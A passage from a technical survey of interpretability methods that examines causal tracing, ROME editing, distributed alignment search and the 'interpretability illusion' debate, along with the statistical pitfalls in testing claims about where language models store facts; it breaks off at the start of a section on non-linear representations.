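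Several neighbouring layers with high scores can look like repeated confirmation, but they share most of their noise. Rahimimovassagh, Brown and colleagues (2026) tested this in *One Mistake, Three Layers*, using a 48-layer network that predicts protein structures. They trained probes on shuffled labels, with the same shuffle at every layer, and counted how often a rule detected a signal that wasn't there. Each layer had its own 5% threshold. If the layers were independent, three in a row would pass somewhere in the network less than 1% of the time, but this happened in 12% to 17% of the shuffled runs. Requiring five in a row lowered the rate to 4% to 7%.

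The same mistake can affect claims about where a computation begins. On synthetic data with a weak signal that started at stage 20, the three-layer rule placed the start at stage 1. The five-layer rule placed it correctly, but with an uncertainty interval from stage 0 to stage 22. The five-layer requirement suits the correlations in that study, so the rule needs to be recalibrated for other networks.

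### Looking at the results early

The usual calculations also assume that the researcher fixed the number of prompts in advance. But people often check the result after a few hundred prompts, stop if it is clear and continue if it isn't. An ordinary 95% interval accounts for only one check, so stopping this way raises the error rate above 5%.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, provides intervals that remain valid however often the researcher looks. For a score between 0 and 1, averaged over $n$ independent trials, the simplest version has half-width

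$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\,\delta}{\pi^2 n^2}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the total error rate, such as 0.05, and the amounts $\delta_n$ sum to $\delta$ over all possible values of $n$. At 2,000 trials the half-width is 0.070, whereas the same bound gives 0.030 for a single planned look. A second version adapts to the observed variance. It gave a half-width of about 0.005 on GPT-2 small circuits whose recovered fractions were all close to 0.96.

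For a search over $K$ components, Asiaee's simplest suggestion is to replace $\delta$ with $\delta/K$. The interval depends on $K$ only through a logarithm, so allowing for a choice among 32 layers widens it from 0.070 to 0.076.

The method also lets an evaluator concentrate on trials that are likely to fail. A plain average would then describe an unusually difficult set of trials, so the evaluator weights each score by the trial's intended probability divided by its actual sampling probability. Always drawing some trials from the intended distribution keeps the weights from becoming too large. Concentrating on likely failures helps to find them but can slow down confirmation of a good result. In one test on an image classifier, confirming a fidelity of at least 0.90 took 131 trials instead of 64.

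Asiaee notes that a valid interval doesn't guarantee that the score measures the mechanism of interest. For example, a patch after the last layer would have a very narrow interval around 1.

Bounding the score creates another problem in a search. Asiaee sets negative recovered fractions to 0 and those above 1 to 1. Suppose a patch has no average effect but moves individual prompts up or down with a standard deviation of 0.3. Setting the negative values to 0 raises the average to about 0.12, and more data won't reduce it. A search over layers would then favour those where patching has the most erratic effects. Allowing fractions from −1 to 2 and rescaling that range would avoid most of this bias, but the simple interval would be three times as wide.

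## Testing a claim about where a fact is stored

Choosing a layer carefully is not enough to show what its effect means. Many tests have examined whether such effects support the claim that GPT models store facts in the MLPs of their middle layers. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) reached this conclusion in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* with a method called causal tracing, then used the conclusion to decide which weights to edit.

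### Causal tracing step by step

Causal tracing is activation patching in which the recipient is a noisy copy of the donor prompt. Meng and colleagues used GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer OpenAI model, and 1,000 prompts that it completes correctly. One example is "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it continues with "Seattle". They ran each prompt in three ways:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt normally and the researchers save its activations. The correct answer has an average probability of 27.0%.
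2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens ("Space Needle"). The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings. The average probability falls to 8.5%.
3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back the clean vector at one position and one layer, then let the rest of the network run.

A site's indirect effect is the probability in the restored run minus the probability in the corrupted run. The full gap between the clean and corrupted runs is 18.6 percentage points.

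The effects were large at the last position in the last layers (the late site) and at the last token of the subject in the middle layers (the early site). Meng and colleagues called the late site "unsurprising" and the early site "a new discovery". They note in an appendix that restoring the final vector at the last position "naturally" restores the original scores, as it must in any transformer. Their claim therefore rests on the early site alone.

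The early site's average effect peaked at 8.7 points at layer 15, or 47% of the gap. However, an appendix gives a restored probability of 15.0% there, which would be a rise of only 6.5 points. To find which components were responsible, the researchers restored MLP outputs and attention outputs separately. Restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. Restoring MLP outputs then recovered up to 6.6 points at the last subject token, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs.

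A further experiment restored the clean vector at the last subject token while holding the later MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Vectors from the lowest layers lost their effect, while vectors from higher layers mostly kept theirs. Freezing attention outputs instead did not produce this difference. This is good evidence that the early vectors affect the output through the middle MLPs. However, the frozen MLP outputs also add values computed from a noisy input to the residual stream, so interference may cause some of the lost effect.

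The architecture also makes some of the shape of the early site's curve predictable. The curve has to end at zero, as it does for any position before the last. Before the first layer, the vector at the end of "Needle" holds only a fragment of the name, and attention has to bring in the rest. Any model that assembles a name at its last token and later passes the result on will therefore show a rise followed by a fall. Beyond this, tracing shows how deep the peak is and how much of it depends on MLPs.

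### From the trace to an edit

Meng and colleagues proposed that each middle MLP layer takes in a vector identifying the subject and outputs properties of that subject, which attention later copies to the last position. They also conjectured that any fact could be stored equally well in any one of these layers. To test the idea, they built ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes one weight matrix in one layer.

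The second matrix of an MLP, $W$, turns a vector of neuron activations $k$ into an output $Wk$. ROME treats $k$ as a key that identifies the subject and $Wk$ as the value stored under it. To move the Space Needle to Paris, the experimenter first averages the key at the subject's last token over 50 short random prefixes, which gives $k_*$. Gradient descent then finds an output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing what kind of thing the model takes the subject to be. Finally, the experimenter updates the matrix:

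$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}.$$

Multiplying $\hat W$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$, which summarises keys from a sample of Wikipedia text, shapes the update so that other keys keep roughly their old values.

On 7,500 invented facts from the CounterFact dataset, ROME made the new answer more probable than the old one in nearly every case, and for 96.4% of paraphrases. For similar subjects, whose answers should not have changed, the true answer was more probable 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing. When Meng and colleagues repeated the edits at different layers and tokens, the edits worked best at the last subject token and generalised best around layer 18, close to the peak found by tracing. They took this as evidence that they had an understanding "not only of *where* factual associations are stored, but also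 *how*".

The success rate on the edited prompt is weak evidence about where the fact is stored. Gradient descent chose $v_*$ because it produces the new answer, so success mainly shows that the layer has enough influence on the output. A rank-one edit can even work through a dormant pathway. The comparison between layers is better evidence, but it is between two averages over many facts.

### Whether tracing predicts where edits work

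Both averages can peak in the middle layers even if the trace of a particular fact gives no information about where to edit that fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested this fact by fact. They traced 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. For many of these facts, the largest effect lay outside layers 4 to 9, the range that existing editing methods used. They then edited every fact with ROME at nine different layers, one at a time, and scored each edit by

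$$\frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}},$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new, false answer. If a fact is easiest to overwrite where the model stores it, this score should be higher at layers with a larger tracing effect.

At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was near zero. In a regression across layers, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

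These figures alone could mislead, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last. There was little variation left to predict, and much of the 94.7% probably reflects poor edits at layer 28. Hase and colleagues therefore also used three other editing methods: MEMIT, which spreads a ROME-like update over several layers, and fine-tuning of either one layer or five. They applied all four methods to five editing problems:

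| Problem | Input | Goal of the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection | normal prompt | raise a false answer |
| Tracing reversal | normal prompt | raise the answer the model gives under noise |
| Fact erasure | normal prompt | lower the true answer |
| Fact amplification | normal prompt | raise the true answer |
| Fact forcing | prompt with a noised subject | raise the true answer |

Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average. Tracing could have explained much of the rest, but it added at most 3.2 percentage points. It did no better for erasure, where knowing a fact's location should have been especially useful. The results were similar with GPT-2 XL, a second dataset, other window sizes and scores based on paraphrases.

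Fact forcing with fine-tuning was the partial exception. Tracing explained about 3% of the variance there, compared with about 1.5% elsewhere, and the relationship was statistically significant. Fact forcing is also the only problem in which the edited model receives the noisy input that causal tracing uses, which suggests that tracing partly measures how a network recovers from noise. Even here, Hase and colleagues found that ignoring the trace and always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better.

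An unreliable trace could also produce such weak relationships. In a small case study with GPT-2 XL, *KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) traced one fact through three wordings. The trace peaked at layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and layer 20 for a third version. If rewording typically moves the peak this far, a trace of one prompt can predict little, wherever the fact is stored. Averaging the traces of several wordings before comparing them with edits would test the storage claim more fairly, but it would not justify choosing a layer from a single trace.

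### How noise, measure and window size move the peak

Zhang and Nanda repeated the tracing experiment in GPT-2 XL and varied three of its settings. They used 145 pairs of factual prompts so that they could corrupt a prompt either by adding noise or by swapping its subject for a similar one.

Restoring five MLP layers at a time at the last subject token gave a clear peak near layer 16 when the subject was corrupted with noise, but that peak mostly disappeared when the subject was swapped for another. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times as high with noise as with a swap. Noise also removes information the two subjects share, which a swap leaves in place, so part of the peak under noise may come from restoring general information that has little to do with the city.

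Noise can also push the network into states that it never reaches on ordinary text. Zhang and Nanda tested for this in GPT-2 small, on completing sentences about John and Mary. On normal prompts, the heads that copy a name to the output put 0.58 of their attention on the correct name. Under noise, they put 0.26 on the correct name and 0.21 on the wrong one. Restoring the heads that normally direct their attention recovered the whole logit difference after a name swap, but only about half of it after noise. The noise had damaged the copying mechanism as well as removed information.

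Zhang and Nanda recommend swapping tokens rather than adding noise where suitable pairs exist, because swapping keeps the model on ordinary inputs. They don't conclude that peaks under noise are illusory, and for some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, swapping produced the sharper peak.

Changing the measure changed which token mattered most. The table gives the summed effect at the last subject token divided by the summed effect at the subject's middle tokens.

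| Corruption | Measured by probability | Measured by logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Swapped subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |

Meng and colleagues added noise to the subject and measured the probability of the answer. With noise and the logit difference instead, the subject's middle tokens have more effect in total than its last one. When an answer is improbable, a moderate rise in its logit barely changes its probability, so measuring probability favours sites that have a large effect on their own and hides those that contribute a part. Swapping the subject instead of adding noise weakened the peak across layers, but it gives stronger support for the last subject token.

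The window size affected the peak's height. Zhang and Nanda compared restoring several MLP layers together with restoring each layer separately and adding up the effects. For windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, restoring the layers together gave a peak 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times as high as the sum of the separate effects. Restoring single layers gave only a weak peak, at layer 15. The layers in a window may have an effect together that none has alone, or the restored window may simply block corrupted information from getting through. Either way, the result applies to the block of layers and doesn't show that the layer at its centre is special.

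### Tracing in newer models

Researchers still use causal tracing to choose which layers to edit. *Moir* (2026), a knowledge-editing study, traced base and instruction-tuned versions of three recent models for this purpose. The measured effect peaked at layer 4 in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3, the peak moved from layer 8 to layer 14 after instruction tuning. The peak plausibly also depends on how the model handles the prompt, since instruction tuning seems unlikely to have moved the model's stored facts up six layers.

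The most informative replication is *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Park and Jo, 2026). Park and Jo found the early MLP site and the late attention site in Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and again in two masked diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, which fill in masked words using the text on both sides instead of predicting one word after another. Park and Jo also regard the late site as expected.

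In a GPT model, the last subject token is the first position with access to the whole name, so the architecture makes it a likely place for information about the subject to appear. Diffusion models help test whether the early site depends on this restriction, because every token of the name has access to all the others. The early site was still at the last subject token in these models. Dream may have inherited this from Qwen2.5, since it started from that model's weights, but LLaDA was trained from scratch. The peaks were weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models, even for facts that both kinds of model predicted with similar confidence.

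The replication partly shares the original method's limits, because it also used noise, probability and windows of layers. But Park and Jo added two other methods, disabling MLPs and gradient-based attribution, and both pointed to the same region.

They then edited facts at many layers and tokens. The best layers for editing only partly overlapped with the traced site, so they chose each model's layers by measuring edits directly. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) had likewise cited Hase and colleagues as a reason to test edits layer by layer.

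### Applying the same methods to grammar

Under the knowledge-neuron thesis, a stronger version of the storage claim, MLPs work as a memory for facts and a handful of neurons can store one fact. A useful control is to apply the same methods to something that isn't a fact. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) did this with grammar, such as the choice between "that horses" and "those horses", in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*

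In BERT, an older Google model that fills in missing words, the standard search for knowledge neurons found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". These grammatical neurons were as concentrated as those for facts and lay in the same layers. Setting the neuron for "these" and "those" to zero lowered the probability of plural words such as "several", but also of "scattered", which often accompanies plurals but doesn't require one. Niu and colleagues infer that these neurons hold patterns of word use rather than knowledge. The shifts in probability were also mostly too small to change the model's choices. In the grammatical tests they report, editing the neurons overturned at most 5.2% of them.

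This control shows that finding a few influential neurons is not evidence of a memory specifically for facts. MLPs could still store both facts and grammar. Niu and colleagues also ran causal tracing on grammatical sentences and could no longer distinguish an early site from a late one. They couldn't distinguish the two for many individual facts either.

Niu and colleagues tested ROME with two new criteria. After an edit that moved Canada's capital to Rome, GPT-2 XL completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but still wrote that Ottawa is the capital of Canada when the sentence began with "Ottawa". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. They conclude that ROME changes associations between particular words.

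That conclusion seems right, but it is a stronger objection to the word "knowledge" than to the claimed location. Meng and colleagues had already reported that ROME's edits work in only one direction, and a model could store the two directions separately. "Toothache" and "tooth pain" also produce different keys, so the key-value account already implies that an edit to one may miss the other. This is still a serious practical problem, because someone who overwrites a fact under one name may leave it available under another.

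### Optimised edits at random places

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, asked how much a successful edit proves about any location. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned Llama model with 1,024 attention heads. An earlier method had trained probes to tell true answers from false ones, picked the 16 heads with the most accurate probes, and added a steering vector at each.

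In an initial control, steering at the selected heads made the model's answers more truthful and informative than steering at 16 randomly chosen heads ($p \approx 10^{-8}$). But the same activations determined both the choice of heads and the vectors added, so a random head with a poor probe also received a poor vector.

Wang and Veitch then optimised the edit for each set of heads by training a small change to prefer truthful answers. At the selected heads, the optimised edit worked about as well as fine-tuning the attention output weights throughout the model, and it often worked just as well at random heads. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five where editing that head alone matched the full fine-tuning, even though none of the five had an accurate probe.

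The single-head result may overstate how little location matters. The edit adds

$$\langle a, o\rangle\, W b$$

to the residual stream, where $o$ contains the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer and $W$ is the layer's output matrix. The restriction to one head applies to $b$, which sets the direction of the edit. It doesn't apply to $a$, which sets the strength for each input. An edit at an uninformative head can therefore use information from the other 31 heads in its layer. Restricting $a$ as well would be a stricter test. And at the other 19 heads, the edit did not match full fine-tuning, so location made some difference.

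The main lesson still holds despite these doubts, and it applies to ROME, which also optimises what it writes. A random-location control is fair only if the edit at each location is optimised as well as the edit at the favoured location. Otherwise, the comparison may only show that one edit suited its location better.

Wang and Veitch add that "localization" can mean very different things. In the weakest sense, it means only that some edit at the location changes the behaviour, which any successful edit proves by definition. In the strongest sense, it means that the location is unique, or at least necessary. Monitoring truthfulness by watching a few heads requires the stronger sense.

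### If tracing and editing answer different questions

Hase and colleagues argue that the mismatch they found between tracing and editing results refutes neither method. In their view, tracing shows where a network's activations carry information about a fact, while editing shows where changing the weights best alters the output.

The defence is reasonable, but it removes one of the two pieces of evidence for the storage claim. Meng and colleagues had presented successful edits as confirmation of what tracing found, but the edits can't confirm it if the two methods test different things. Nor can they confirm it if, as Meng and colleagues conjecture, any middle layer could store a given fact, because an edit could then succeed in a layer where the model had not stored it. Hase and colleagues state this as a hypothesis: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

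In one example from Benz and colleagues, a ROME edit seems to override a fact without replacing it. GPT-2 XL continues "Elon Musk was born in" with "South Africa". When they applied the unembedding after each layer, "South" became the top token at layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the birthplace to Germany, "Germany" was the top token by layer 24. If the edit had simply replaced the stored country, "Germany" should have become the top token at about layer 42 too. However, this is a single fact, and an unusually strong $v_*$ could also make "Germany" appear early.

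Some parts of the storage claim are better supported than others. The role of the last subject token has the best support, because tracing and editing both support it in several models, although it looks less dominant when effects are measured by logit difference. The evidence for MLPs over attention is fairly good, since the freezing experiment and later tests with disabled MLPs both support it. The evidence for particular middle layers is weak, because the peak shrinks or moves when the corruption, the window or the wording changes.

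Tracing also doesn't show that the middle MLPs store the fact in their weights, because a restored MLP output depends on the clean input that the MLP received. These MLPs may instead amplify and reformat something that earlier layers retrieved.

### Patching weights instead of activations

*Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) proposes an experiment to separate these two possibilities. It needs two models with the same architecture, a base model and a specialised model that has acquired an ability the base model lacks. The experimenter copies one component's weights from the specialised model into the base model and runs the same prompt.

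Suppose a component with weights $\theta$ turns an input $x$ into an output $g(x;\theta)$. With the specialised model as donor, the two kinds of patch insert different things into the base model:

$$\text{activation patch: } g(x_{\text{spec}};\theta_{\text{spec}}), \qquad \text{weight patch: } g(x_{\text{base}};\theta_{\text{spec}}).$$

A head that only passes on a signal from earlier layers will look important under activation patching, because the copied output already contains the signal. Under weight patching, the head receives the base model's input, which lacks the signal, so it has nothing to pass on. Weight patching also avoids the main problem with edits, because the weights come from ordinary training and were not optimised to produce the effect that the experiment measures.

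Sun and colleagues applied the method to instruction following in pairs of base and instruction-tuned Llama models with 3, 8 and 13 billion parameters. They measured how far a patch moved an intermediate vector towards a direction that represents the instruction. When the instruction was to write in capital letters, activation patching mainly identified attention heads in the middle layers, while weight patching mainly identified individual MLP neurons in early layers.

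Further interventions supported different roles for the middle heads and the early neurons. Disabling the heads badly damaged performance, and disabling the neurons also damaged it. Restoring the heads alone recovered little of the loss, while restoring the neurons recovered much more. Sun and colleagues conclude that the early neurons are candidate sources of the ability and that the middle heads gather and route what the neurons supply. They also traced backwards from the heads to find the neurons that feed them, and these partly matched the neurons found by weight patching. The match is weaker support than it looks because both searches score neurons by the same weight changes multiplied by a gradient.

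The method shares some problems with the interventions it is meant to improve on. Sun and colleagues took their measure at the layer where steering best recovered the behaviour, and they kept only six tasks for which the steering direction worked well. Testing every neuron exactly would take about 20 days for the largest model, so they screened neurons with an approximation. The approximation agreed with the exact method on 80% of the top 1,000 neurons in the smallest model, but on only about half in the two larger ones.

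One way to test whether causal tracing locates stored facts is to fine-tune a model on a new fact, then copy the changed weights into the original model one component at a time to find which components carry the fact. If causal tracing locates storage, its results on the fine-tuned model should peak at those components. This would check causal tracing against a known difference between two models, which it has lacked so far. The test would still only show where fine-tuning stored the new fact, and pretraining may have stored the location of the Eiffel Tower somewhere else.

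## Testing a claim about a direction or subspace

Patching a whole layer or MLP is a coarse test, because one activation vector carries many kinds of information. Take the earlier sentence about John and Mary, which ends "John gave a bottle of milk to" and which GPT-2 small completes with "Mary". At the last token, the residual stream holds information about the names, the order they came in and the kind of word that should come next. Patching the whole vector transfers all of it. To test a claim about the order alone, a researcher has to transfer the order and leave the rest in place. Many researchers expect trained networks to encode such a property along a single direction, or in a subspace spanned by a few directions, so they patch only that part:

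$$h' = h + \big((h_{\text{donor}} - h)\cdot v\big)\,v.$$

Here $v$ is a unit vector. The patched vector has the donor's value along $v$ and the recipient's value along every perpendicular direction.

### Searching for a direction by its effect

A researcher can test neurons one at a time, but there are infinitely many directions. Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, finds one by gradient descent. The researcher starts from a hypothesis, such as "the model records whether the repeated name came first or second", and then proceeds as follows:

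1. Take a donor and a recipient prompt, and work out which answer the model should give if it combined the recipient's names with the donor's order.
2. Patch along $v$ at a chosen site and record the output.
3. Adjust $v$ to make the expected answer more likely, without changing the network's weights. Repeat over many pairs.
4. On new pairs, count how often the patch produces the expected answer. This share is the interchange accuracy.

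The search therefore selects $v$ for the same effect that we measure in the last step. Testing on new pairs shows whether the effect generalises, but not how the patch produces it. In an MLP with 3,072 neurons, gradient descent can adjust 3,072 coordinates, and its updates will follow any route to the output that increases the effect.

### A patch that works through an unused coordinate

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a network in which one can check such a route by hand. The network turns a number $x$ into the hidden state $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs twice the second coordinate plus the third, so its output is $x$. The first coordinate is disconnected, meaning that it has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it is always zero, although changing it would change the output. Only the third coordinate carries $x$ to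 the output.

Now patch from a donor with $x=-1$ into a recipient with $x=1$ along $v = (1,1,0)/\sqrt2$. The two hidden states differ by $(-2,0,-2)$, and the component of this difference along $v$ is $-\sqrt2$, so

$$h' = (1,0,1) - \sqrt2\cdot\frac{(1,1,0)}{\sqrt2} = (0,-1,1), \qquad \text{output} = 2(-1)+1 = -1.$$

The output matches the donor's exactly, but the third coordinate is still 1. The inputs' difference along $v$ came from the first coordinate, but the patch also changed the second because $v$ has nonzero components in both.

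This works for any two inputs, so a search could return this direction, and it would have perfect accuracy on new data. Ablation doesn't expose it either. Removing the recipient's component along $v$ gives $(0.5,-0.5,1)$ and an output of 0, and setting the third coordinate to zero also gives an output of 0.

Replacing more of the hidden state does expose it. If we copy each of the first two coordinates from the donor, the state becomes $(-1,0,1)$ and the output stays at 1. Replacing the whole plane therefore has no effect on the output, even though replacing one direction within it changes the output as much as changing the input does.

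### A dormant pathway in GPT-2 small

Makelov and colleagues looked for the same pattern in indirect object identification, the task of completing sentences like the one about Mary and John. According to an earlier analysis of the circuit, four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal at the last token about which name position to avoid. Heads in later layers read this signal and copy the name from the other position. The MLP in layer 8 sits between the two groups, and the earlier analysis found no significant role for it.

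The researchers used DAS to find one direction in this MLP's neuron activations and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They tested both directions with names, objects, places and a sentence template that they had not used in the search. The table shows how much each patch reduced the logit difference between the correct name and the repeated one. A 100% reduction would leave the model with no preference between the two names on average.

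| What the patch replaced | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP direction, connected part only | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP direction, disconnected part only | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual direction, connected part only | 127.5% | 63.1% |

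Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the correct answer, while patching one direction inside it removed nearly half of the logit difference.

The MLP's second matrix $W$ explains how this can happen. It turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 residual-stream coordinates, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the activation space have no effect on the output. Any direction splits into a disconnected part $v_n$, with $Wv_n = 0$, and a connected part $v_r$ perpendicular to it. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the donor's and the recipient's activations, the patch changes the MLP's output by

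$$\big(\Delta\cdot v_n + \Delta\cdot v_r\big)\,Wv_r.$$

The first term is the route from the toy example, in which a difference that the network ignores determines how strongly the MLP writes $Wv_r$. Removing $v_n$ eliminates this term, and doing so reduced the effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. If we correct for the rescaling of $v_r$ to length 1 and assume that effects are proportional to what the MLP writes, the first term accounts for about five sixths of the original effect.

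In ordinary runs, the MLP's output barely distinguished the two name orders along the direction that the later heads read. After the patch, it distinguished them strongly, with the opposite sign. The researchers also ran DAS on the activations of an MLP with random weights, scaled to produce outputs of the same size. They kept the real MLP in place and added to its output only the change that the patch caused in the random MLP's output. Patching along the resulting direction reduced the logit difference more than patching along the original one had. The existence of such a direction therefore depends on the MLP's position between the two groups of heads and doesn't require the MLP to have learned anything about names.

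The residual-stream direction passed the same checks. Its "connected" part is the part that three of the name-copying heads can read, and removing the rest made little difference. The direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction that most strongly shifts those heads' attention from one name to the other, compared with about 0.03 for random vectors. Of all the heads and MLPs, only the four heads known to supply the signal wrote different amounts along it for the two name orders.

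Patching a direction at a bottleneck isn't enough to show that the network uses it. Makelov and colleagues recommend searching in the residual stream because information at that position can't bypass the patch, but the three coordinates in their toy example of a misleading patch are also the only route from input to output. Measuring which heads write to the direction gives better evidence that the network uses it.

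### Why such directions should be common

Suppose an early head writes a signal along a residual-stream direction $s$, a later head reads it, and an MLP in between plays no part. Makelov and colleagues argue that this MLP will probably still contain both ingredients of a misleading patch.

The connected ingredient exists because $W$ has more inputs than outputs and, in the models the researchers checked, full rank. Some pattern of neuron activations will therefore make the MLP write exactly $s$. The disconnected ingredient exists because the MLP receives the whole residual stream, including the signal. Its first matrix preserves that information, and its non-linear function destroys only some of it. In GPT-2 small, a linear regression on the neuron activations recovered the residual stream's component along randomly chosen directions with an average $R^2$ of 0.71. When the researchers shifted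 the residual stream along a random direction by 1% of its typical length, a linear classifier on the neuron activations correctly identified which way they had shifted it 87% of the time.

They also worked out that the effect is largest when the disconnected and dormant parts have equal length. If the disconnected part has length $\cos\theta$ and the dormant part $\sin\theta$, the effect is proportional to $\cos\theta\sin\theta$. In the direction that DAS found in the layer-8 MLP, the lengths were about 0.65 and 0.75.

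The argument makes it likely that such directions exist in many MLPs, but it doesn't predict how often a search will return one when the same layer also contains a direction the network uses. The experiments covered two tasks.

### Facts and rank-one edits

The second task was factual recall in GPT-2 XL. For each of 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, Makelov and colleagues trained a direction in an MLP's activations at the last subject token. They trained it so that patching it would make the model give the donor's answer. These patches often succeeded, but patching the whole MLP activation or only the connected part of the direction had almost no effect.

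Each of these patches has an equivalent weight edit. The patch adds the vector $a = (\Delta\cdot v)\,Wv$ to the MLP's output at the patched token. If $u$ is the recipient's activation there, replacing $W$ by $W + ab^\top$ adds the same vector whenever $b\cdot u = 1$. So if an MLP contains a misleading direction for a fact, there is also a rank-one edit that changes the fact, whether or not the MLP stores it. Unlike the patch, the edit applies at every token, but the researchers found that this made a negligible difference.

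In layers 20 to 35, they could also start with an edit made by ROME, the method of Meng and colleagues, and closely approximate it by intervening on a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, the score for producing the new answer fell below 0.001, where 1 is complete success. This could explain how ROME works in layers where causal tracing found little, as Hase and colleagues reported.

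### The reply from the developers of DAS

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They first apply the removal test to the coordinate the toy network really uses, $(0,0,1)$. The network's output depends only on the component along $(0,2,1)$, so the connected part of $(0,0,1)$ is $(0,0.4,0.2)$. Patching along this shorter vector has only 20% of the full effect, so the test would count the network's real pathway as an illusion.

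This figure depends on the length of the connected part. The table gives the output after patching from $x=-1$ into $x=1$. An output of −1 means the patch succeeded completely, and an output of 1 means it had no effect.

| Direction | Whole direction | Connected part, original length | Connected part, rescaled to length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0,1)$, the coordinate in use | −1 | 0.6 | −1 |
| $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, the misleading direction | −1 | 0.2 | −1 |

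Rescaling removes the loss, although Wu and colleagues state in a footnote that it makes the loss larger. The test still doesn't distinguish the misleading direction from the other one, because both fail at the original length and both pass after rescaling.

The test can separate them only after someone chooses the boundaries between components. Suppose the first two coordinates belong to an MLP and the third is the residual stream carrying $x$ past it. Within the MLP, the connected part of $(1,1)$ is the dormant coordinate, and patching it has no effect. Without such a boundary, the example has no correct answer. Makelov and colleagues show that, in a rotated set of coordinates, $(1,1,0)$ carries the input to the output while other directions are disconnected or dormant. They defend the usual boundaries with evidence that attention heads and MLPs do different kinds of work.

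The reply is therefore right that a large disconnected part is not itself evidence of a problem. Activations naturally vary in ways that don't affect later layers, and a direction that follows this variation will have a disconnected part. Patching exactly along the difference between two activations is the same as patching the whole component. Patching along only the connected part, rescaled, has the same effect on the component's output, however much of the difference is disconnected.

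Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2 small. The MLP direction flipped only 4.2% of answers, which they interpret as a failure to find any relevant structure. They point out that the logit difference can fall by a large percentage when the model's output has barely changed. For example, it falls by about 50% if the probability of the correct name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025.

The warning about the measure is fair, but the model in this experiment started out confident. Its average logit difference was about 3.3, or odds of 27 to 1, and a 46.7% reduction would lower those odds to about 6 to 1. The reply's own experiments also show a problem with the alternative standard. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS on each attention head in layer 8 separately, every head had an interchange accuracy of 0%, including the two that the earlier circuit analysis had identified as carrying the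 signal. They conclude that the information is spread across heads. By the same reasoning, a low flip rate can't show that the MLP direction has no substantial effect.

Their objection to the factual experiments is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts. The expected answer was the donor's answer, so the search tested only whether some direction makes the model return that answer. In the name task, by contrast, the training data included donors with different names, and the expected answer was always one of the recipient's names.

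A later measurement supports this objection. In the conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) found a cosine of about 0.9 between the disconnected part of a learned direction and the difference between the two subjects' activations. The search had largely copied the difference for that one pair, so there is little reason to expect the direction to work for another. Their co-authors on this version include Geiger, who also co-wrote the reply, and they write that the effect appears strongest when the search overfits a small dataset.

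Overfitting doesn't explain the result on the name task, because the direction also worked with new names and a new template. Patching the whole MLP had almost no effect, and the method also succeeded with random weights. Together, these results are good evidence that the MLP doesn't normally carry the order of the names. The MLP could still contain two signals about the order that usually cancel, with the patch changing only one of them. Makelov and colleagues can't exclude this but consider it unlikely. Their argument predicts a misleading direction in every MLP between the two groups of heads, and it would be surprising if all those MLPs contained cancelling signals.

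Much of the remaining disagreement is about which claim a patch should support. Wu and colleagues agree that these directions will be common and regard a well-documented one as interesting evidence of latent causal structure. That is reasonable if the claim is that changing the direction can change the output. A claim about what the network uses when it runs normally needs the additional evidence.

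### A search flexible enough to fit an untrained network

DAS on a subspace of several dimensions amounts to rotating the activation vector, replacing some of the rotated coordinates with the donor's, and rotating back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the search may use any invertible map $\varphi$ instead of a rotation:

$$h' = \varphi^{-1}\big(\varphi(h)\text{ with some coordinates taken from }\varphi(h_{\text{donor}})\big).$$

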